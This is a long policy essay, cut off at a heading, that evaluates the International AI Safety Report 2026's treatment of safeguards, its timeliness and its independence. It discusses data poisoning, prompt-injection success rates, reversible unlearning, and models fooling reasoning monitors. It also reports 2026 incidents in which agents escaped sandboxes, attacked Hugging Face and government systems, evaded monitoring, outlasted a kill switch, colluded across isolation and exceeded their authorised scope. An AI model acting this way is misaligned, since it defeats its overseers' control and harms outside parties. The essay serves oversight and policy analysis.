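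International guidance on safety engineering ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to users last, because a guard can fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues tried to rank AI measures similarly, starting with the removal of dangerous material from training data. But the order does not hold reliably for AI. Early evidence suggests that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge but does not reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore cannot assume that a measure built into the model is better than a filter placed around it, and has to test each against the particular risk.

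## How deeply does the report assess technical safeguards?

The International AI Safety Report judges technical safeguards more readily than organisational practices. The 2026 edition has a table of 17 kinds of safeguard, with a short explanation, a benefit and a limit for each. But the assessments are rarely longer than a sentence, and the table contains no measurements. For instance, the report calls content filters "a very effective way" to reduce accidental harm and misuse, without giving the share of harmful requests they stop.

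Six of the 17 techniques make the model itself safer, seven monitor or control it while people use it, and four help investigators trace models and AI-generated content after release. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered many of the same techniques ten weeks earlier, more briefly but sometimes with more numbers.

### Safeguards built into the model

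**Data curation** means removing harmful material before training. Bengio and colleagues call this effective against some undesired capabilities. It is difficult because the datasets are huge and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who is using it and why. Developers also have to worry about sabotage. The Key Update reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model of any size misbehave in response to particular prompts. A filter built to remove a whole subject may be no good at finding 250 planted documents, and vice versa.

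**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** starts with a model that can already write. People rate its answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Bengio and colleagues consider this an effective way to teach a model to be helpful and harmless. Its weakness is that people sometimes approve of the wrong things. In one of their examples, a model praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

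Nearly all leading models go through adversarial training, which makes them harder to misuse by training them on examples of attacks. But developers need examples of specific failures to train against, and attackers keep finding new ones.

**Machine unlearning** tries to suppress a dangerous ability that the model already has, such as knowledge of biological threats. It is more targeted than the other methods, but it can also damage harmless abilities, and attackers can often reverse it. The 2026 edition's pages on safeguards and open-weight models describe robust unlearning only as challenging. The earlier, shorter Key Update by Bengio and colleagues is more useful on this point to an engineer deciding whether to rely on unlearning, because it reports that further training (fine-tuning) on fewer than 100 examples can undo it.

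The table also includes pluralistic alignment, which trains a model to take differing viewpoints into account, and methods for verifying safety by studying a model's internal computations or constructing mathematical proofs. Bengio and colleagues note that experts disagree about how promising these verification methods are, that developers have hardly used them in products, and that the proofs do not yet scale to large models. Remarks like these help a regulator tell which safeguards providers can adopt now and which are still research, but they are scattered through the text, and some safeguards have none.

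### Safeguards around the model

Of the safeguards in the table, Bengio and colleagues call only content filters "very effective", but these filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Adding more layers helps, but the Key Update points out that an attacker can still design an attack to break each layer in turn.

The report gives an unusually practical warning about monitoring a model's written reasoning. A model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to do so while still misbehaving. A developer who wants the monitor to stay useful therefore has a reason not to use its findings in training.

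Human oversight means that a person reviews the system's decisions or can override them. The International AI Safety Report describes this as essential in some safety-critical uses. But people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and nobody can check every answer from a chatbot with millions of users. Sandboxing limits what an AI agent can reach, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet or editing files. This limits harm effectively, but it rules out any task that requires that access.

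Watermarking is one of the tools for tracing content after release. The developer adds a pattern that people do not notice but a detector can find, such as a slight bias in word choice, a change to an image's pixels or a signal in a sound wave. Watermarks help researchers follow the spread of AI-generated content, but people can remove or forge them. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe several improvements, including a method that still works after some image editing, but conclude that the defences lag behind the attacks.

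### Half of attacks within ten attempts

The 2026 edition's section on safeguards has one chart of how well they work, which shows the success rate of *prompt injection* against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. In the Key Update, which has an earlier version of the chart, Bengio and colleagues define prompt injection broadly, as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Each point is the proportion of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts, shortly after the model's release.

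The attack success rate has fallen over time but "remains relatively high", according to Bengio and colleagues. The Key Update is more exact, describing the decline as slight and putting the success rate at about half when attackers have ten tries. The models labelled on its chart are Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Grok-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A rate of this kind is easy to misread because it depends on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, a rate of 50 per cent within ten attempts would mean about 7 per cent for a single attempt and about 97 per cent within fifty. These figures are only illustrations, since real attackers learn from their failures and some attacks may never work on a given model. Still, a regulator who wanted to set a maximum success rate would also have to fix the number of attempts.

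The captions also omit how success was defined, how skilled the attackers were and whether every model faced the same attacks, all of which a regulator would need to know. If the attacks differed between models, some of the decline could be due to those differences rather than to the safeguards. The Key Update's caption also gives July 2025 as the latest release date, but the chart includes GPT-5, which came out in August.

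The data also come from the industry. Bengio and colleagues attribute the rates to AI developers and credit a study by Zou and colleagues, as cited in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model and the tests the company ran on it. Anthropic has little to gain from showing that attacks on leading models often succeed, so the overall level is fairly credible. But it has an interest in how its own model compares with its rivals' models, so the differences between companies deserve more caution.

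The same study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other contributors. This shows that there are many ways to defeat the safeguards, but without the total number of attempts, it doesn't show how likely any one of them is to work.

### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

Many of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model, so they don't work on a copy someone has downloaded. Protections inside the model remain, but anyone with the weights can try to train them away. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, users can keep the old one. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a dangerous model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

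The Key Update reports that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It describes techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as "immature", and estimates that these models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability. If that gap persists, a dangerous ability that a company now keeps behind filters may be available without them within a year.

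Someone who stole a closed model's weights could also run it without the company's filters or monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but wrote that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. Safeguards that stay with the weights are therefore valuable for closed models too.

The pages on open-weight models also state what developers ought to do, which the report rarely does. Bengio and colleagues write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of these models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The evaluation should include additional testing, because other people can fine-tune the model and remove its protections. This is the closest these pages come to a requirement, but they don't list the tests or set a pass mark.

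### One sentence and the study behind it

The report's most specific claim about any safeguard is that data curation, here meaning the removal of harmful examples from training data, can prevent adversarial fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than defences added later, though it may also reduce useful abilities. The report bases this claim on a single study from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

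O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to find out whether a model that had never read about biological threats would be harder to turn into a dangerous one. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the others, the team built a filter that could work in two stages:

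1. A list of key terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents, flagged any text that contained at least two of them. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed without a further check.
2. A small model that the team had trained to recognise dangerous biology then read the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through.

In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had flagged. These were 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase.

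The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. Before using the test, the team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

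On the repaired multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the most strictly filtered one 35. On the harder version, they scored 36 and 24 per cent, so the filtered model did no better than chance. General abilities hardly changed. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1 per cent on four standard tests and the filtered one 55.5.

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues describe the improvement as more than an order of magnitude, which is evidently the source of the 2026 edition's "10 times".

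The number therefore measures how much hostile training a model can withstand. It does not mean that filtering reduces misuse, or the number of successful attackers, tenfold. Filtering only makes fine-tuning less useful. Anyone with the weights can still do it, contrary to what the sentence in the 2026 edition suggests.

O'Brien and colleagues qualify their result by noting that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but they leave the question to future research.

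The filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant passage, as it might if the model could search the web. Adding *circuit breaking*, extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely fixed this weakness. But no combination of defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

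The results also don't necessarily carry over to commercial products, because the models were small, handled only text, weren't trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. And a model that can answer multiple-choice questions about biology can't necessarily help someone build a weapon.

The 2026 edition also cites the study for the view that filtering works better on "broad domains of knowledge" than on narrower behaviours. Much like Ziosi and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues make a different distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that a model can learn from only a small share of its training documents, and not for general tendencies. An engineer who read only the report's summary of the study might apply filtering to the wrong problems.

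### What an engineer or regulator would still lack

For someone who has to build this safeguard or check it, the two documents compare as follows:

| What they need | The 2026 edition | The study it cites | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Remove harmful material from the training data | Key terms, a classifier and published code | Which subjects and languages a commercial developer should cover |
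| Performance level | "10 times more effectively" than later defences | Scores before and after filtering; resistance for 10,000 steps | How much resistance is enough |
| Test method | None | Repaired question sets and several kinds of attack | Whether the scores predict real danger |
| Cost | "High costs", without a figure | Under 1 per cent of the computation for training; a day and a half on 80 chips | The cost for a leading model, including any lost usefulness |

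The row on cost is the most awkward, because Bengio and colleagues list high costs among the reasons why filtering is difficult, citing an industry-affiliated paper, while the study they rely on for the benefits found that the filter cost little, at least at the scale tested. Both could be true, because a more careful filter for many languages and subjects might cost far more. But a provider could quote the 2026 edition to argue that filtering is too expensive, and a regulator would have to open the study to find the counter-evidence.

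A twelve-page section cannot fairly be expected to give all these details for 17 safeguards. A survey is supposed to summarise the research and point readers to it, and this works well for data filtering. The report cites a public paper by O'Brien and colleagues, who have released their code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the texts they filtered out. A competent engineer could repeat most of the work from these materials.

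Other citations are less helpful. Bengio and colleagues cite twelve works for the claim that simple modifications can defeat a model's safeguards, but do not indicate which of them contains a test that a regulator could adopt. Some citations ultimately lead to company documents that omit the details. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had disclosed precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

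Because the report is a survey, it cannot cite a performance level for safeguards that nobody has agreed on. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues conclude that there are few shared metrics for how mature safeguards are and how well they perform in the real world. The 2026 edition adds that best practices for safeguards "are not yet established".

The references are a good guide to methods and evidence, but a regulator would have to decide for itself what results are good enough. After reading *Deep Ignorance*, for example, it could ask a provider which subjects it filtered from the training data, whether the model still lacked that knowledge after hostile fine-tuning, and what happened when the model could look the information up.

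### How much rests on companies' own papers

In the 2026 edition's reference list, an asterisk marks "industry-affiliated" works. These are papers that a for-profit AI company published, or that have more than half of their authors at such a company. The Key Update's rule is slightly stricter, counting a preprint as industry-affiliated if at least half of its authors are at such a company.

Of the 17 favourable verdicts in the table, 14 cite no marked works. Only marked works support the verdict on human feedback, which cites a 2022 Anthropic paper, and the verdict on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The verdict on watermarks and metadata cites one marked work and two unmarked ones. Marked works are more common as evidence of limits. They appear in five entries, including those on adversarial training and content filters, so companies have evidently published a good deal about how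 their safeguards fail.

The asterisk only covers ties to industry, however. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't have one, but Stephen Casper, one of its two lead authors, also belongs to the 2026 edition's writing group. Seven of the study's ten authors list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, and the institute helps run the report's secretariat. These ties are no reason to distrust the study, which is easier to check than most, but they show that an unmarked reference can still come from someone connected to the report.

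The evidence about safeguards in actual products, including the prompt-injection rates, comes largely from developers. Bengio and colleagues write that companies increasingly deploy systems with several layers of safeguards, and all three of their references for this claim have an asterisk. They also mention that OpenAI used some of the new techniques against tampering in its open-weight gpt-oss models, and that hostile fine-tuning did not bring these models up to the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI is the only source for that result.

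This is hard to avoid, because companies have the records of what users ask and what the filters miss. But it means the evidence is least independent on the question that laboratory studies leave open: whether a safeguard still works, at an acceptable cost, in a product with millions of users.

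## How quickly does the report go out of date?

The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, so its newest sources were about two months old at publication. By early October 2026 they were ten months old. If the next edition also takes just over a year to appear, people will still be relying on this one when its newest sources are fourteen months old.

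The International AI Safety Report describes existing reviews of AI capabilities, including itself, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field", although its press release called the edition "up-to-date". How much the report's age matters depends on what a reader looks up. One entry was out of date after three weeks, while several of the general judgements look stronger now than they did in February.

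### Anthropic's new policy

The comparison of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the edition came out. It was a comprehensive rewrite, built on what Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer (2026), in *The end of voluntary pauses*. They reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

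An out-of-date International AI Safety Report may set too high a standard, whereas an old technical reference usually sets one that is too low, because engineers have since found something better. Under the EU's Code of Practice, best practice is what providers accept as best, so the standard can fall when a provider withdraws a commitment. A regulator who relied on the old version of Anthropic's policy might credit the company with a promise it no longer makes.

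### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's entry lasted longer, mainly because no model had yet reached Critical, the top tier. The company first treated a launch as High risk in cybersecurity, one tier below, on 5 February, two days after the edition came out. It did so as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

At the Critical tier, the table has OpenAI halting further development until its safeguards and security controls meet a set standard. What happened in the summer was more complicated:

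- On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).
- On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
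- On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.
- On 3 September it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations, as it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The pauses therefore came before the designation, and a restricted release followed it. This could be consistent with the table if OpenAI had concluded by September that its safeguards met the Critical standard, because the condition for a halt would no longer have applied. But the entry doesn't specify what the standard requires or who checks it, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether OpenAI kept its commitment.

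At the end of September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The table lists the risks covered by OpenAI's framework as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An agent that exceeds its instructions doesn't fit neatly under any of these, so the entry would have misled anyone using it to predict when OpenAI would stop a release.

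### Sandboxes and monitors after the 2026 incidents

Bengio and colleagues judged that sandboxing works but prevents some useful tasks. In August, OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, during a cybersecurity test. According to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by the London law firm Fladgate, OpenAI disclosed in September that agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. Google, Anthropic and Meta confirmed containment failures of their own.

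These cases don't refute the verdict outright, since a sandbox that holds still limits harm. Some of the failures were also partly due to mistakes in setting up the tests. For example, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations. But the only drawback the entry lists is that a sandbox prevents some useful work. It omits the risk that the agent gets out, which now looks more important, so an engineer who read the entry might not think to test for it.

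The evidence is less direct for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which Bengio and colleagues consider effective but sometimes unreliable. Fladgate lists evading monitoring among reported behaviours, but doesn't say whether the monitors read the models' reasoning or only recorded their actions. This is compatible with the warning, but it doesn't show how often monitors that read reasoning fail.

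The incidents also bear on the executive summary's claim that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the Hugging Face attack to them, so that case doesn't meet the definition. The claim is still defensible, but a government relying on it in October 2026 would want to know about an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government agency. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* describes the intrusion as the first known attack by a rogue AI on a government agency.

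### The half-hour task

One of the edition's headline findings is that AI agents can complete, in 80 per cent of attempts, software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. The length of the tasks they could complete at this success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at the same success rate.

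If agents could do half-hour tasks in December 2025 and that length doubled every seven months, they would reach four-hour tasks in about September 2027, which fits the edition's projection of hours-long projects by 2027 or 2028. If it doubled every 4.2 months, they would get there around the end of 2026. Both dates are extrapolations, and Bengio and colleagues point out that real-world projects are messier than the test tasks.

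On the looser criterion of 50 per cent success, the edition gives just over two hours for the best systems. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has since put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so both the edition's figure and the test need replacing.

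In July, the UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs gave a doubling time of four to seven months, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026). The edition published five months earlier had given only the slower figure, seven months.

The forecast for mathematics fared worse. Experts quoted in the edition gave even odds that AI models would correctly answer 55 per cent of the very hard problems in FrontierMath by 2027. The best result in October 2025 was about 25 per cent, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Phillips notes that the UN panel was reporting 88 per cent by July 2026. The figures may not cover the same problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in June (*FrontierMath Tier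 4 (v2)*, 2026). But the gap is probably too wide for these differences to explain fully.

Figures like these affect risk management because many developers tie their safeguards to their models' capabilities. A company that planned its safeguards around the edition's projections would have had less time than it expected. The chart of attack success rates is also ageing. It stops at models released in August 2025, so a regulator can't use it to tell how well the safeguards on this year's models resist attack.

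### What has held up

The edition's broader conclusions, such as its advice to layer safeguards, have lasted better. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The manual shutdown served as a second layer, although a slow one.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that safeguards designed for an agent acting alone may fail together when agents cooperate, a problem the advice on layering doesn't resolve. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The edition's condition that layers should be independent is therefore more important and harder to meet.

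The doubts expressed in the edition about the effectiveness of company frameworks have also held up. Anthropic's change of policy and the events at OpenAI over the summer have since added to the reasons for doubt, though they have also made the table of frameworks less accurate.

Evidence of how safeguards perform in the real world is still thin, despite the news about failures. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from this number without knowing how many times agents ran without incident. According to Infostart, the UN panel found in July that existing safety tools often depend on test data released by companies. This supports the edition's view, but the two assessments are not fully independent because Bengio helped lead both.

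Some of the report's claims last because they are so general that hardly any news could overturn them, such as that safeguards are imperfect and that more evidence is needed. The specific claims went out of date fastest, such as which version of a policy applies and how long a task an agent can complete. A regulator needs specific claims to check a company's conduct, so the longest-lasting claims are often the least useful to it.

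### Do the Key Updates solve the problem?

Bengio and colleagues introduced the Key Updates to keep up with a field that can change significantly within "months, sometimes weeks", according to the first update's abstract on the website of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

The updates have not kept that pace. The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, more than eight months after the 2025 edition. The second followed six weeks later, and a full edition ten weeks after that, in February 2026. No update seems to have come out since, so readers had no new assessment when OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level or when agents escaped from their test environments.

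The two updates also cover different subjects, so each subject got only one update between the full editions. Each Key Update is a separate document and doesn't change the text of the earlier edition, so readers of that edition have to know that the update exists, find the relevant passage and work out what it replaces.

Publishing more often would help, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wanted the first update to keep the report's high standards, expert input and international backing, all of which take time. A warning takes less time to produce than an assessment of safeguards. On 21 September, IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) covered the UN panel's response to the Hugging Face attack, less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their findings. The panel's fuller report is not due until next year, according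 to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

No publication schedule can remove the delay caused by secrecy. The Australian intrusion happened in June, but the public learned of it on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it. Even a reference revised weekly would have missed it for three months. Faster incident reporting would reduce this delay more than more frequent Key Updates would.

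As the report goes out of date, documents that rely on it can too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which updates the previous year's statement, draws research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent work. Its organisers revised it over several rounds of comments from participants. Yearly updates suit a list of research priorities quite well, because open problems usually last longer than company policies.

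### How other technical references keep up

The International AI Safety Report comes out often compared with standards and reference documents in other industries. America's National Electrical Code has a new edition every three years. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards at least every five years. Under its Industrial Emissions Directive, the EU aims to update its reference documents on the best available techniques for industrial plants at least every eight years.

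These intervals work because the technology changes slowly. The wiring in a house is much the same after three years, but if the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every 4.2 months, it grows about sevenfold in a year. Machinery committees can also wait until the market has adopted a new technique, whereas an AI developer that did the same might release its next model before that happened.

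The report could be updated between editions with little effort, as older references are. The publisher of the National Electrical Code can issue interim amendments that change individual provisions between editions. Standards bodies also number their versions and mark old ones as withdrawn, so a manufacturer can look up which text is current. The comparison of frameworks in the report's 2026 edition still lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, with nothing to indicate that the company has replaced it.

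## How independent and authoritative is the report's judgement?

Most of the report's verdicts on safeguards are about a sentence long, so a reader who doesn't open the cited studies has to take the verdicts on trust. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and no government had to approve it. Not needing approval lets the report come out quickly and include unwelcome conclusions, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

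### How a draft becomes the report

The writing team had more than 30 members. Under Bengio, the chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most came from universities, research institutes and think tanks. None gave a leading AI developer as an affiliation. Bengio and colleagues describe a review in stages:

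1. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects.
2. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations had nominated. It also went to 24 Senior Advisers, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and to companies and civil society organisations.
3. The writers considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate".

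Reviewers could comment on the report but had no vote on its content. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. If members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they can't find one, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules were meant for the first report, but the UK government was still presenting them, including the provision on dissent, while the second edition was under way.

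Two disclaimers limit how far the long list of names can be read as endorsement of the report. The Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only", and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, the individual writers and advisers, or even the chair.

Bengio's presence on that list is odd, since as chair he had the last word on the text. Presumably he is included because a summary of the literature can differ from his own opinions, which are well known. He has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a fear that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has ridiculed. A reader who sides with LeCun may accept that the summary is separate from Bengio's opinions and still be uneasy that Bengio chose the writers and settled their disputes.

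Some of the nominees work for governments and some don't. On the UK government's list of July 2025, China's nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Canada's was its chief science adviser, Japan's was a Sony executive, and the EU's was an adviser in its own AI Office. In every case, their comments on a draft were expert advice and did not amount to their government's consent. A regulator can fairly cite the 2026 edition as the conclusion of a large group of specialists after wide review, but not as evidence that 29 governments agree that content filters are "very effective".

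### Ties to governments and companies

The British government commissioned the report and has supplied much of its staff. Of the 14 people in the 2026 edition's secretariat, nine were at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collates the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The report also relies on research by the UK institute's staff, such as *Deep Ignorance*.

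However, the International AI Safety Report states that its writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The 2026 edition's account of its process gives no sign that British officials used their position to change a finding, though an outsider would have trouble detecting it if they had.

The Crown owns the text, but its open licence lets anyone copy and reuse it, so a government that disliked a finding could not easily withdraw it after publication. Dependence on the UK government is more serious for future editions, which need a secretariat. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide one until they settle on a long-term international home.

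*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, named three possible hosts for the report's secretariat and found a weakness in each. The network of national AI safety institutes was the logical successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had done similar work well but was "somewhat exclusive". The International Science Council had less geopolitical baggage but also less secure funding. Two years later, the secretariat had not moved.

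Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They included at least seven of the twelve developers whose safety frameworks the edition compares. It is reasonable to let companies correct mistakes in descriptions of their own policies, but review also lets them argue against unflattering descriptions. The edition names the reviewers but doesn't publish their comments, so outsiders can't tell which they did. The published edition still includes doubts about whether the frameworks work, which suggests that the companies did not get everything they might have wanted.

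About 30 civil society organisations read the same draft. They are a counterweight to the companies, but not a wholly external one, because at least five of them, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team.

The 2024 rules provide for transparency about contributors' interests. The edition's contributor pages list affiliations, which don't show whether a contributor owns shares in an AI company or consults for one. The European Commission publishes declarations of interest for the experts on its Scientific Panel, and the report could include similar declarations without taking longer to produce.

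### Why the United States is missing

The 2026 edition's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. As recently as July 2025, the American nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. Bengio has confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The US government does not seem to have given a reason for the decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist who asked about it. It is unclear whether the government objected to something in the text or no longer wanted to be associated with this kind of international project.

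The United States' conduct elsewhere makes the second explanation plausible. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025). RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that American officials did not want the summit's statement to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. In January 2026 the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. But it did comment on drafts of the report, which a government that wanted nothing to do with the report would be unlikely to do, so an objection to the text can't be ruled out.

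The US government's absence probably had little effect on the evidence. Nine of the writers were at American universities, and the large American developers took part in the review. Given the disclaimers, signing would not have committed the government to any of the findings.

The US government's decision not to support the report takes away some of the report's authority. Many of the leading developers are American, and one that was resisting a European regulator could point out that its own government had declined to support the document. However, the report's publication without the backing of the country where much of the industry is based is also some evidence of its independence.

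### What the climate panel does differently

The UK government said the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) helped inspire the report's principles. Like the IPCC, the report reviews existing research, relies on a large team of experts and puts drafts through outside review. But the IPCC has two procedures that the AI report lacks.

Each large IPCC report comes with a short summary for policymakers, which government officials go through with the scientists and approve line by line. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments also help define the questions and review the drafts, while the experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and writing the report.

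A government can't easily dispute a sentence it has already accepted, which would be valuable in a document that regulators wanted to hold companies to. But approval takes time. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six or seven years, partly because of extensive review, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. ChatGPT is not yet four years old, so an AI assessment that took that long would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

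The procedure can also make a summary less candid. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls it the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem" because it lets governments filter what the scientists say. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report did not need every government's agreement, so the United States could only leave its name off. If unanimous agreement had been required, the United States could have delayed the report or bargained over the wording.

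IPCC authors use certain words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Readers can therefore tell whether a claim about sea level is firmer than one about rainfall.

The AI report mostly relies on ordinary words. Its executive summary calls it "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, without indicating which is most probable. "Very effective" is also vague. One regulator might take it to mean that a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests, and another that it stops 80 per cent.

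Calibrated terms would slow the report down a little, because the writers would have to agree on a rating for each claim. Many of the ratings might be "low confidence". Numerical probabilities would not always help, since a precise figure can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But a rating of the evidence would suit the table of 17 safeguards well. It would show which verdicts rest on many studies and which on one, and the writers could add it without any government's permission.

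### Is the report too narrow?

Detailed published criticism of the report is hard to find. The clearest example is the 2024 Carnegie paper *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published before either full edition. It credits the project with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, but describes the project as having a narrow scope, a "limited set of stakeholders" and a short mandate that was nearly over.

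The mandate was longer than expected. The civil society reviewers of the 2026 edition came from several continents, which partly answers the complaint about stakeholders. The scope has become even narrower, but Bengio defends this in his foreword as a division of labour with other bodies.

The paper itself proposed something close to this. Its abstract recommends both a UN-led process on AI issues in general and an independent annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment's version warns that if the UN led both, the narrower report could lose speed, focus and independence. The paper therefore objected less to this report's narrow scope than to the lack of a broader report alongside it.

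### The UN's scientific panel

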